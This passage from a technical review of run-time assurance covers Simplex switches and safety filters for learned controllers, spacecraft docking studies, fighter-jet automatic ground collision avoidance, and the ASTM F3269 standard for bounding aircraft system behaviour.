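The simplest measure is the number of times the backup takes over. This count treats a moment of braking the same as a parachute landing, and it does not separate necessary takeovers from needless ones, which fighter pilots call nuisance activations. Engineers therefore also record how long the backup stays in control, or the share of time the primary controller is in control.

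The share of time the primary controller is in use can also be a misleading measure of performance. Miller and colleagues trained one switch to use the primary controller as much as possible and another to keep a vehicle in a zone behind the one in front. In the car-following task, the first switch used the primary controller 65 per cent of the time and the second only 6 per cent, yet the average gap between the vehicles was almost the same (12.3 and 11.6 units) because the backup controller was good at following.

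For filters, engineers often add up the size of the corrections. The total depends on the primary controller as well as the filter, since even a perfect filter has to make large corrections if the primary controller is unsafe. Invasiveness, the size of a single correction, doesn't show whether the rules themselves are too strict, a weakness already noted for "minimally invasive" filters. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a monitor for robots working beside people always chooses the least restrictive action its policy permits, but the policy may still be too cautious.

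Other measures describe sets of states. Safe-set volume is the share of states that the method accepts as safe, while the filter-inactive set contains the states in which the filter leaves the primary controller's command unchanged. Both count states that the machine may never visit. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) compared learned safe sets for a small racing car and counted how many gates it passed along the track. Three of the methods had no safety violations:

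| Certified share of drivable states | Average number of gates passed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 132 |
| 27% | 159 |
| 21% | 94 |

The largest set did not give the best result. The overview suggests that the network behind the 27 per cent set was most precise in the states that mattered for the task. The methods also used different sensor inputs and filters, so the table does not isolate the effect of set volume.

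In the same study, adding a small buffer at the boundary reduced performance much less than slowing the car's approach to the boundary everywhere. With a filter that let the safety function fall only slowly, the car passed 120.8 gates without a violation. Letting the function fall twice as fast raised the figure to 125.5, but only 98 per cent of runs were safe. Adding the buffer then brought safety back to 100 per cent, and the car still passed 124.9 gates.

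Other recent filters also make caution adjustable. *AnySafe* (2025) calibrates the threshold at which a learned filter intervenes when a robot sweeps objects towards a forbidden area. In tests, a stricter setting made the filter intervene earlier, and both settings kept the objects out. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives separate guarantees for safety and restrictiveness. A proof by induction shows that once the filter has found a command sequence that ends in a safe state, it can always find another. The restrictiveness guarantee is only probabilistic.

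### Four designs for docking a spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* tested four switch and filter designs on a simulated spacecraft that starts 9.85 kilometres from its target. The spacecraft's speed limit falls as it gets closer, but its primary controller does not account for the limit. All four designs enforced it. The table gives each design's average computing time as a multiple of the fastest design's.

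| Design | Relative computing time |
|---|---|
| Switch, set computed in advance | 1 |
| Filter, set computed in advance | 3.3 |
| Switch, simulated backup | 11.3 |
| Filter, simulated backup | 13.3 |

Simulating the backup controller added far more computing time than using a filter instead of a switch, even though the simulation looked only five seconds ahead. The study recommends a safe set computed in advance where engineers can define one, switches where processing power is scarce, and filters for real operations if the computer can handle them. It reports only relative times, so we can't tell whether any design would be too slow for the one-second control cycle.

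The switch with a simulated backup chattered, while the other switch held the spacecraft at the speed limit. The monitors were not the only difference, because the first switch's backup steered towards a parking orbit and the second's corrected the speed just enough to stay at the limit. A backup that does only what is necessary can therefore make a switch behave much like a filter.

### Neural Simplex: returning control and learning from takeovers

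In early Simplex designs, a primary controller that issued an unsafe command stayed off until someone turned it back on, and could then repeat the mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems with a system that returns control automatically and retrains the primary controller, a neural network, while the backup is running.

Two rules have been proposed for returning control to the primary controller. The system can simulate the primary controller for several cycles and return control if the simulation triggers no further takeover. Or it can use hysteresis, waiting until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

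One simulation applies the distance rule to a rover that has to reach a target among 12 obstacles. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the monitor switches to the backup controller if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The backup brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives on. The primary controller gets control back when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch to the backup for the next four cycles.

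While the backup controller drives the rover, the network still computes a command in every cycle, and the system simulates the command's effect one step ahead. The system adds the result to the training data, with a large penalty if the command would have been unsafe. This way, the network can learn from unsafe commands that the rover never executes.

The backup took over in only 456 of 10,000 runs, but in those runs it was in control for an average of about 16 seconds. That is longer than the average run with the original network alone, which lasted about 14 seconds.

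Phan and colleagues tested the network without a backup before and after retraining. They ran it from 1,000 starting positions and stopped each run at the first unsafe command. Retraining reduced the number of runs stopped this way from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates. But the obstacles were in the same positions in training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to that course.

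The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once it is given, so the backup can only turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. It triggered the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network always issued an unsafe command and the retrained one never did. The guarantee covers only dangerously low blood sugar, because turning off the pump can't lower high blood sugar.

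In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) also use data from the safety controller to reduce switching, but they try to change the learned controller as little as possible.

### Why an agent can come to depend on its safety layer

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out commands and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Suppose an agent in the wall example earns more reward the closer it gets to the wall, and a Simplex switch protects it during training. It can request full acceleration all the time and still stop just short of the wall, because the backup controller brakes for it. The agent can therefore earn a high reward without learning to brake. If it started at rest 1.75 metres from the wall without the switch, it would hit the wall at 1.87 metres per second.

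In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to measure how often this happens. They used a pendulum and two versions of spacecraft docking, with ten random seeds for each set-up. The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with the learning method PPO and a Simplex switch whose safe set engineers defined in advance.

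| Training method | Docked, switch on | Docked, switch off | Interventions per run, switch on | Violations per run, switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No switch, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Switch, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Switch, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Switch, agent learns from the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

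The penalty affected safety the most. Without it, agents constantly broke the speed limits, whether or not they had trained with the switch. The agent in the last row recorded the backup's command as its own, so it never learned what was wrong with its request. It failed to dock, and without the switch its runs ended after about 18 steps, nearly all of them in violation.

Agents depended most clearly on the switch when it worked by simulating its backup controller. Agents trained without a penalty then docked in 92 per cent of runs with the switch and 34 per cent without it. Training with a penalty narrowed the gap to 73 per cent with the switch and 46 per cent without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty docked about 90 per cent of the time with or without the switch. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with RTA always carries a risk of dependence, and that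 the random seed partly determines whether it develops.

Across all experiments, the most reliable method was to train without RTA and penalise violations. That is only possible if the agent can crash without consequences, as in a simulator. For training on real hardware, they recommend RTA with a penalty for each intervention. A Simplex switch with a safe set defined in advance was better for training than a filter. They attribute this to the switch intervening late, which lets the agent explore more.

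Phan and colleagues found a similar effect on a pendulum. They trained agents with two learning methods for a million steps each. Agents that learned from the backup's replacement commands made an unsafe request in all 1,000 test runs, while those that learned from their own unsafe requests, with a penalty, made none. But this does not hold for every learning method, since Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum agents learned successfully from corrected commands with a method called SAC.

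RTA can also help training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents that choose both a command and how long to hold it, aiming to send fewer updates. Without RTA and its penalty, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

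### Do learned switches keep the guarantee?

Another way to avoid needless takeovers is to train the switch. Lazarus and colleagues did this for the parachute drone, which had to stay inside a geofence in random winds. They used a linear formula based on position, speed and wind so that engineers could inspect it. The trained switch gave a better trade-off between staying inside and avoiding needless deployments than a rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the fence.

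Lazarus and colleagues built the trade-off between safety and performance into the reward, so the switch is designed to allow some risk. The reward falls by 1 point if the aircraft leaves the geofence and by α if the switch opens the parachute. If α is 0.1, a switch that maximises its reward will let the aircraft fly on as long as the chance of leaving the geofence is below about 10 per cent.

Miller and colleagues tried to remove that risk by making the penalty for an unsafe state so large that no reward could outweigh it. For a system with n states, they set it to

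p = −r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for a single step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The total reward can never exceed r_max/(1 − γ). A switch that decides from the current state alone will either reach an unsafe state within n steps or never reach one, because after n steps it must have begun to repeat itself. Even after discounting, the penalty is therefore larger than any possible reward. If a safe switching rule exists, the rule with the highest reward must be safe.

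The proof applies only to a rule that is exactly optimal, and training a neural network does not ensure that. The penalty also becomes impractical for large systems. With γ = 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, a million states would require a penalty with more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues instead replaced n, the number of states, with the number of steps in a training run. For 400 steps, that gives a penalty of about 1,485.

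The table compares the learned switch with one that calculates which states the primary controller could reach. It shows how much of the time the primary controller was in control under each switch, over 100 random runs of each task.

| Task | Learned switch | Reachability switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car following | 65% | 20% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
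| Aircraft avoiding ground and leader | 89% | 48% |
| Four followers | 47% | 54% |

Neither switch caused a violation in these runs, but 100 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The reachability switch was also not a fully correct Simplex monitor because, except in the car-following task, it checked only whether the primary controller would soon break a constraint, not whether the backup could still recover.

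The learned switches reduced needless takeovers in most tasks, but they do not keep the Simplex guarantee. Engineers could restore the guarantee by letting a verified monitor override the learned switch, but that would bring back the monitor's needless takeovers.

### When the safety layer improves the task

A safety layer helps most when the primary controller is poor. In the docking experiment, adding the switch to agents trained without a switch or a penalty raised their success rate from 47 to 60 per cent. Agents that had learned to respect the speed limits gained nothing from the switch, succeeding 68 per cent of the time without it and 67 per cent with it.

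The backup must also leave the machine able to continue its mission. Without a safety layer, the drone in Lazarus and colleagues' simulations left its geofence in about a quarter of flights. The backup, a parachute, could prevent that if opened in time, but the drone still would not reach its destination.

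## What did automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft show?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) showed in everyday service that an automatic mechanism can take control at the last moment and still leave the primary controller free to do its job. The primary controller is a human pilot, and the backup is a single recovery manoeuvre. The US Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in autumn 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

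The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has blacked out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. According to DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. AFRL attributes about half of all F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground.

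### One recovery, step by step

The system runs in the background throughout the flight and repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the aircraft's position and motion from GPS and other navigation equipment.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain in an onboard digital map, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path clears the buffer, the pilot keeps control. Otherwise the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which means that the wings produce lift of five times the aircraft's weight.
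5. Once it calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain, it hands control back.

This is a Simplex switch with a simulated backup and a latch. Its release condition is weaker than membership in the backup sets described earlier, because at release the aircraft has only escaped the ground it was about to hit and is not in a state it can hold indefinitely. If the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft may descend again, and the monitor then has to trigger another recovery.

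A short calculation explains why the system predicts a path instead of using a fixed altitude. Suppose the aircraft is diving at an angle γ with its wings level, and pulls up at n times g while its speed v stays constant. Before it is level, it loses a height of

(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)),

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second in a 60-degree dive, a 5 g pull costs about 480 metres. At twice the speed it costs about 1,920 metres. A fixed altitude that was low enough for the slower dive would be far too low for the faster one. Rolling upright first costs more height, about 173 metres for every second in the slower dive.

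### The rescue over Arizona

In May 2016, the system rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The table combines accounts from Hobbs and colleagues and from Shapiro's Air Force magazine article, *Point of Recovery*. "Two" was the student's call sign.

| Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|
| Above 17,000 | The pilot passes out and the turn becomes a dive |
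| 12,500 | The instructor, in another jet, radios "two recover" |
| 11,000 | A cockpit voice warns "altitude, altitude", and the instructor calls again |
| About 9,000 | The instructor calls a third time, and Auto GCAS starts the recovery |
| About 8,000 | The cockpit warning changes to "pull up" |
| Below 4,400 | The aircraft comes out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground |

By Shapiro's account, the student was less than four seconds from death when the system took control. A pilot who blacks out under high g is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). No warning could have worked in the time available. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and, according to Lockheed Martin, then pulled harder himself, so both he and the system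 contributed to the end of the recovery.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to Shapiro, doing no harm means that the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Not interfering means that it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

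There are good reasons for this order, though it looks backwards for a collision avoidance system. A sudden 5 g climb is dangerous if another jet is flying just above. Fighter pilots also dive towards the ground on purpose, so a cautious monitor would interrupt them constantly. Pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when no collision was imminent, would probably be enough to make pilots do so. A monitor that misses a few dangerous cases may therefore save more lives than one that intervenes needlessly, because pilots are more likely to leave it on. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

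The drawback is that the system does not protect the aircraft during landing, refuelling and the other exceptions already described, or when it flies at an excessive angle of attack, where the wing meets the air too steeply.

### The 1.5-second criterion

The designers quantified "do not interfere" by measuring each activation's "time available", the time left before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still work. If the manoeuvre started with zero time available, the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

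In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors (the g they were pulling), and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. The designers used these results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation should not count as a nuisance.

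In the 60-degree dive at 200 metres per second, 1.5 seconds is about 260 metres of height. Allowances for map errors, sensor errors and delay must all fit within that margin. If they need more, either the system will activate unnecessarily or the risk of hitting the ground will be higher. An accurate terrain map is therefore needed both for safety and to avoid nuisance activations. The 1.5-second criterion is based on what alert pilots find comfortable. This is appropriate for a system that should act only when the pilot is not alert, but it doesn't help set the margin for a machine without a pilot.

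Pilots can choose the "norm" setting, whose buffers suit most flying, or "min", which shrinks the buffers for very low flight and gives less protection. They can also interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because its recovery manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, is the one they are trained to fly. Test pilots also trusted it more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable.

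A wrong sensor reading could make the recovery cause a crash. For example, if the navigation system reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS might roll it over and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software checks called System Wide Integrity Management look for such faults, so that no single failure can cause a crash in this way.

### A working system that waited two decades

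The Air Force Research Laboratory conceived the system in the 1980s. In the 1990s it worked with Sweden on a version for the F-16 and the Swedish JAS 39 fighter. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) describes that version. According to Shapiro, the technology was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data.

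In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that this analysis counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots had reacted too late or been incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

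The final test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. The test pilots reproduced typical F-16 accidents and checked for needless activations. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes an engineer who, on the last flight, saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor while the system did not activate.

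### Aircraft saved, and an argument about counting

In the newest count, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had already credited it with 12 F-16s in 2022, according to The Aviationist, so either there have been no further saves or nobody has updated the figure. The number of pilots saved still exceeds the Air Force's 2016 forecast that the system would save ten lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service.

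The Air Force's 2022 figures also included three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin accepted only one of them. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes all three:

- In December 2016 a disoriented pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot recovered without an automatic takeover.
- In June 2020 a pilot over Alaska rolled almost upside down in cloud. The system took over at 13,520 feet and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. This is the case that both sides accept.
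- In March 2021 a pilot looking for another jet entered a 42-degree dive over the Pacific at some 800 miles per hour. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

The first case was a successful alarm. The third looks more like a save, and the aircraft's height loss of 2,790 feet is plausible, since the formula above gives about 2,700 feet for a 5 g pull. But the F-22's simpler system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map, and going below that altitude does not prove that a crash was imminent. Any count of saves depends on a judgement about what the pilot would have done without the system. The counts also leave out needless fly-ups and crashes that happened anyway, so they cannot give a success rate. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground-collision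 deaths, but that figure does not measure its record in service.

### Spread to other aircraft, and the crashes that still happened

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, about seven years ahead of the original plan, according to Lockheed Martin (2019). By 2022, all active F-22s had their own version of the system. Nearly all the Air Force's F-35As also had Auto GCAS, but only about two-thirds of its F-16s did. Many of the remaining F-16s had older, analog flight controls. Israel has ordered the system for its F-16s.

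The US Navy was slower to adopt automatic recovery. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes a related system that adds automatic recovery to the older F/A-18 Hornet's existing terrain warnings. The newer Super Hornet and its electronic-warfare version, the Growler, still had only warnings. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting both with Auto GCAS.

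The clearest reason Auto GCAS did not prevent some crashes is that the aircraft lacked it. The Navy acknowledged in budget documents that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. In October 2024, a Growler hit the ground near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both crew members.

An F-16 crash in April 2018 is harder to interpret. A pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost consciousness in a descending half-loop. Air Force Times' *Report Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high G maneuver* (2018) reports that he was incapacitated for five seconds and began to recover about a second before impact. The jet hit the ground at 57 degrees nose down. At 200 metres per second, pulling out of a dive at that angle at 5 g would take about 440 metres of height, but the jet would fall only about 170 metres in its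 last second. A recovery would have had to start no later than several seconds into the blackout, and low-level displays leave little room for that. The crash counts as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the system was installed, switched on and able to act in that manoeuvre.

### How far the precedent reaches

Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a late takeover can be effective and acceptable to the pilots it overrides. It is weaker evidence for putting a learned controller in the pilot's place, mainly because pilots rarely need it. It made 12 saves in about 12 years across hundreds of F-16s, while some of the learned docking agents described in the previous section triggered about 250 interventions in a single run.

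Small failure rates matter more when a system is used often. If each takeover worked 98 per cent of the time, 12 takeovers would have a 78 per cent chance of all succeeding, but 1,000 would lead to about 20 failures. The flight tests are more reassuring because they included many more takeovers, about a dozen per flight hour. None of the 1,670 failed, so the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2 per cent, which could still mean two failures in 1,000 takeovers. This estimate assumes that the tests were representative, and test pilots chose the conditions in advance.

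Mountains are also unusually easy to avoid automatically, because they do not move, engineers can map them beforehand, and one manoeuvre avoids nearly all of them. The air collision system considers nine manoeuvres, partly because other aircraft move. A pilot's blackout is unlikely to coincide with an error in the terrain map, but a learned controller that relied on the same map and GPS signal as the monitor could fly towards a hill that neither detected.

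A learned controller is in one respect easier to protect than a pilot, because it can't lose trust in the monitor and need not be able to switch it off. Designers can therefore make the monitor intervene earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment to avoid a collision, if the mission can tolerate the interruptions.

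## What does the ASTM F3269 standard require?

ASTM F3269 requires designers who put an unverified function on an aircraft to surround it with verified parts that can take over, and to use the combination only in conditions those parts cover. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes it through its committee on unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out an architecture and 32 numbered requirements. Designers choose their own methods for finding safe states and building monitors. The standard is voluntary, and neither the US nor the European regulator appears to have formally accepted it as a route to certification.

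### From drone flight to any aircraft system

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was nine pages long and dealt mainly with how drones fly. A working group then revised it after comments from industry and certification authorities, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who took part, explain in a paper also called *ASTM F3269*. The second edition has 21 pages. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two shows these main changes:

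- The scope now includes any system on an unmanned aircraft, and may extend to crewed aircraft and ground systems. A human may act as the complex function or as a recovery function.
- The monitor may check the complex function's commands directly. In 2017 it checked only the state of the aircraft.
- Designers must work out where the system gives protection, which ASTM calls its coverage.
- Several monitors may work together, with an arbitrator to settle conflicts between them.

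The main text also lost the advice to keep recovery functions as simple as practicable and to treat repeated takeovers in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. The first omission is surprising because simplicity was central to Sha's case for a trusted core. Designers still have to verify the recovery functions, so they have a good reason to keep them simple.

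ASTM listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, and the GlobalSpec catalogue still did in June. There is no sign of a third edition.

### Four assured parts around an unassured one

An F3269 system has five kinds of part:

- The complex function is the primary controller, or any other hardware or software that has not been through accepted aviation assurance. It could be a neural network, or a car component with a long service record but no aviation paperwork.
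- The input manager checks incoming data before the other assured parts use them.
- The safety monitor decides which function should be in control.
- The RTA switch carries out that decision.
- One or more recovery functions act as backup controllers.

All of these except the complex function must be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that they meet the level of rigour set by a safety assessment. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the assured parts need the level that the complex function's job would otherwise require. If a failure of that job could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery functions must all meet the strictest level.

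F3269 gives the input manager the task of checking sensor data, which the Simplex designs described so far mostly assumed were good. The input manager first conditions the data, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 700 degrees. It then checks whether independent measurements agree. A heading fixed at north is a valid number, but it cannot be right if satellite navigation shows the aircraft flying in a circle. The input manager also reports the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on. If the monitor checks the complex function's commands, these must also go through the input manager because they come from an unassured source.

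Recovery functions may use only assured data. This rule is hard to meet for a drone that finds landing sites with a neural network, because its emergency landing function can use the network's output only if the input manager can check that output independently.

### Bounds, threshold and four scenarios

Designers have to set two limits, the predefined bounds and the safety monitor trigger threshold. The aircraft is acceptably safe within the bounds, and ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the RTA system. The threshold lies inside the bounds and is the point at which a recovery function takes over. The space inside the threshold is the nominal region, and the space between the threshold and the bounds is the recovery region.

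The 2017 edition divided the time needed for a recovery into several delays, which are still convenient for calculating the threshold. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards a geofence, its predefined bound. If the sensors and input manager take 0.1 seconds, the monitor and switch take another 0.1, and the recovery function needs 0.3 seconds to start braking, the drone covers 7.5 metres before it begins to slow down. Braking at 3 metres per second squared then takes 5 seconds and 37.5 metres, so the threshold must be at least 45 metres inside the fence, plus any safety margin.

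ASTM describes four scenarios, which for this drone would be as follows.

| Scenario | What the drone does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a | Stays more than 45 metres from the fence | The complex function keeps control |
| b | Enters the 45-metre strip, and the recovery function brings it back out | Control returns to the complex function |
| c | Enters the strip and hovers there under the recovery function | The drone is safe, but the recovery function stays in control |
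| d | Enters the strip and then crosses the fence | The RTA system has failed |

Scenario c may occur because the recovery function cannot return the system to the nominal region, or because the complex function keeps issuing commands that would take the system out of it.

If the drone slows to 7.5 metres per second, it needs only about 13 metres. F3269 therefore allows thresholds that change during flight, but ASTM warns that these may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

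F3269's recovery region is easy to confuse with the recoverable region of a Simplex design. A drone 10 metres from the fence and still flying towards it at 15 metres per second is in the recovery region, because it has crossed the threshold but not the bound. But it is outside the recoverable region, because it needs 37.5 metres to stop.

### Working out the coverage

For each recovery function, designers find the set of operating points at which they can show before flight that it would keep the aircraft safe or restore the lost function. For each monitor, they find the points at which they can show that it would detect misbehaviour. The coverage of the whole system is then

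D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

where D_RF1 is the set for the first recovery function, D_M1 is the set for the first monitor, and so on. In words, a point is covered if at least one recovery function works there and at least one monitor works there.

Take a delivery drone that flies at up to 120 metres, and consider only its height.

| Part | Heights at which it works (metres) |
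|---|---|
| Automatic landing | 0–25 |
| Parachute | 40–120 |
| Laser-based monitor | 0–10 |
| Satellite-based monitor | 15–120 |

The recovery functions together cover 0–25 and 40–120 metres, and the monitors cover 0–10 and 15–120. The system covers the overlap, which is 0–10, 15–25 and 40–120 metres.

ASTM notes that coverage may consist of separate pieces like these. But designers must ensure that the RTA system operates only within its coverage, and this drone must pass through both gaps to reach its cruising height. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest either developing another monitor or recovery function for a gap or forbidding operation there. Forbidding it would keep this drone below 10 metres unless a pilot or a certified controller flew it through the gaps.

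### When the monitor is too slow for the parachute

The formula treats monitors and recovery functions separately, so it can count a point as covered even if no monitor there would act in time. Suppose the delivery drone is at 50 metres when its complex function fails and sends it down at 10 metres per second. The satellite-based monitor needs 1.5 seconds to detect the fault. By then the drone is at 35 metres, too low for the parachute and too high for the automatic landing function. The formula still counts 50 metres as covered because the monitor and the parachute both work at that height. For this fault, the parachute protects the drone only if the descent starts at 55 metres or higher.

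Separate unions are therefore not sufficient. Designers could instead consider each pairing of a monitor with a recovery function. Let P_ij be the set of points from which monitor j detects a fault early enough for recovery function i to keep the aircraft within its bounds. The coverage would then be the union of all the sets P_ij. Pairing also prevents a mismatch between hazards, such as counting a point as covered because a monitor detects a geofence violation there and a recovery function can avoid a hillside.

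Nagarajan and colleagues come close to this when they ask for a monitor that can trigger a "suitable" recovery function at every operating point. In their summary of the process, however, they again ask only for one monitor and one recovery function at each point. Brat and Pai (2023) are more precise in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations. They recommend that engineers verify that the backup is safe from any viable state once the monitor has detected a violation. At 50 metres, this check would expose the problem with the parachute.

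Other requirements in F3269 should also prevent a designer from relying on the parachute at 50 metres, which the coverage formula alone would allow. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, and they must set the threshold so that the recovery function can keep the aircraft within its bounds.

### What designers must do and what they should do

ASTM uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Of the 32 numbered requirements, 31 use "shall". This table lists the requirements most important for safety.

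| Subject | Requirement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Measure and allow for all delays, from sensor input to completed recovery | RTAS-003 |
| Transients | Prevent harmful jumps when control changes hands | RTAS-004 |
| Coverage | Calculate the coverage and use the system only within it | RTAS-005 and 006 |
| Threshold | Switch early enough for the recovery function to keep the aircraft within its bounds | RTAS-008 |
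| Component failure | Detect and handle failures of the RTA parts themselves | RTAS-009 |
| Single source | Make sure that exactly one function supplies the output at all times | RS-003 |
| Availability | Have the recovery function's output ready when the monitor selects it | RF-002 |

The single-source rule prevents two controllers from sending conflicting commands to the same actuator. It also rules out the blended designs described earlier, in which the switch mixes the two controllers' commands. Hobbs and colleagues read the second edition as allowing filters that adjust commands, but its requirements still describe a switch. A filter could fit these requirements as a recovery function that receives the complex function's command through the input manager and outputs a corrected version.

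If the aircraft has several recovery functions, the monitor must have a priority scheme for choosing between them. ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. The monitor must also support switching from one recovery function to another, and from a recovery function back to the complex function. Read literally, the requirement to support switching back makes little sense for a parachute. But the 2017 edition recognised "terminal" recovery functions, which keep control until the flight ends, and the 2021 edition accepts elsewhere that a return may be impossible or undesirable.

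Under RF-003, the only numbered requirement that uses "should," a recovery function should signal the monitor when it cannot provide an output. This seems too weak, because without that signal the monitor may select a parachute that has jammed. The general rule on component failures covers the same danger but doesn't specify how the monitor detects the failure.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers prevent chattering, choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate, add safety margins and keep the system's parts separate. A system that repeatedly switched back and forth could therefore comply, as long as the switching caused no harmful transients and the aircraft stayed within its bounds.

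ASTM also recommends that designers not use RTA "as a substitute for poor complex function design", but no numbered requirement sets a minimum quality for the complex function. FAA regulations partly fill this gap by requiring aircraft systems to perform their intended function. Brat and Pai go further than F3269 and would keep the usual assurance obligations on the complex function even when RTA protects it. They argue that nobody can judge whether a design is poor without assurance objectives, and that a better complex function provides a second layer of defence if the monitor or backup has a flaw.

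This disagreement affects the purpose of F3269. If the complex function must meet all the ordinary objectives, RTA adds safety but does not allow the use of functions that cannot meet them. If it doesn't have to meet any, safety depends entirely on the four assured parts. A sensible compromise is to ask for as much evidence about the complex function as engineers can reasonably produce. Nagarajan and colleagues allow for this when they credit earlier research with showing that designers need not treat the complex function entirely as a black box.

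### How it fits with ARP4754 and DO-178C

F3269 is used alongside aviation's existing development standards. Designers use ARP4754A (guidelines for developing aircraft systems) and ARP4761 (methods of safety assessment) to work out how dangerous a failure would be and how rigorous the development has to be, from level A, the strictest, to level E. The assured parts then need the kind of evidence that DO-178C sets out for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. F3269 offers an alternative to that evidence only for the complex function.

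The idea of giving parts of a system different assurance levels is older than F3269. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe two conventional designs under ARP4754A. In the first, a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function it checks meets only level C. In the second, the primary controller meets level A and an independent backup meets level C. For a learned primary controller, they suggest reversing the second design so that the backup meets level A.

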